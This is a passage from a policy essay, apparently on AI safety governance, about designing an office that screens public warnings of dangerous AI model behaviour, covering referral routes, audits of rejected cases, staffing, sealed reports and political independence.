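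The main objection is that a second route favours people with contacts, and that researchers could use their places to help friends. The limit of five cases makes each place valuable, which discourages waste but might tempt researchers more to trade favours. The office could publish how each researcher's referrals turned out and give some of the 30 places to people outside well-known institutions. A public score might make researchers too cautious to refer a strange warning, so it should count the referrals that deserved a full review, whether or not the danger proved real.

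### Checking the rejected warnings

The usual way to look for missed warnings is to reread a random sample of the rejected ones. In the illustration, first readers reject about 4,485 cases. Rereading a tenth of them at two hours each would take about 900 hours. The sample would contain 0.3 real dangers on average, and none in most years.

Finding no real dangers in a random sample of rejected cases would be weak reassurance. If the rejected cases contained 28 real dangers, a one-in-ten sample would still miss all of them about one time in 20. Random rereading is better at finding common mistakes, such as a reader who rejects every report in poor English or regularly files incidents under the wrong heading.

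To measure sensitivity, the office could disguise 100 past warnings that proved true and mix them with the new ones. Reading them would take about 70 hours, and the result would usually be within about seven percentage points of the readers' true pass rate for such cases, which is close enough to show whether sensitivity had halved. But old warnings may be easier to recognise than a new kind of danger, and an AI reader's training data may include them. The office could therefore write some new test cases. Each year it could also check whether anyone had reported that year's confirmed dangers earlier, which would take little work but find only the misses that later came to light.

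### A deadline and a written reason

The official would have 30 days to act on each escalated case, refuse it or ask for more work, and would have to give a written reason. When refusing a case, the official should name the evidence that would change the decision, so the sender knows what to look for. If each reason took ten hours to prepare, the 45 cases would take 450 hours a year. Six months later, the office could ask what had happened to each case, as Korea's government does with its recommendations.

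An official can meet a deadline by giving a vague refusal or repeatedly asking for more work. The office could allow only one extension and have someone outside it review a sample of the reasons officials give. A harder problem, as Hoefer points out, is that a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a company's frank report to show what the company knew. A compromise would protect the act of reporting but leave the company liable for the harm.

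The office would need between 10 and 11 people for casework, including the second route, the checks on rejected warnings, written reasons and a short standard reply to every other sender. Managers, lawyers and security staff would bring the total close to the 15 that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, although their estimate was for at most 1,000 reports. The office in this illustration could handle 20,000 submissions because merging removes three-quarters of them and first readers spend an hour or less on each case.

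### Secrecy and political control

The student's report contains inputs that could help someone make a biological weapon, so she could submit it in two parts. The open part would name the model and describe the kind of danger. The sealed part, which only a few cleared specialists could read, would contain her inputs and the model's answers. The Federation of American Scientists' plan would keep a model's architecture, training data and training methods out of reports, because thieves could use them to build competing systems. The specialists would need legal permission for some tests. O'Brien and colleagues note that a tester might break the law by making a controlled substance to check that a model's design works.

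Secrecy can also hide a poor decision, since outside experts can't challenge a refusal without seeing the evidence. To limit this, the seal could expire after a year unless a specialist gave a reason to renew it, and the office could publish the number of sealed cases. Some details would remain dangerous much longer than a year, so a specialist would have to keep renewing those seals.

The main weakness of a system that ends with one official is political control, because that official may serve a president who doesn't want to hear the warning. The federal testing centre, CAISSI, already had limited independence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's staff now answer informally to a White House office. If the screening office relied on the centre's specialists, the White House could influence both the review and the decision.

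The office could send the short list to the official, an inspector general and senior members of both parties in Congress at the same time. A separate body could examine the worst cases afterwards, and CSET has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Sending the list to more people increases the risk of leaks, and specialists may write less frankly if they expect politicians to use their words. The extra recipients could therefore get only the open part of each case and the official's written reason, unless they had clearance and asked for the sealed part.
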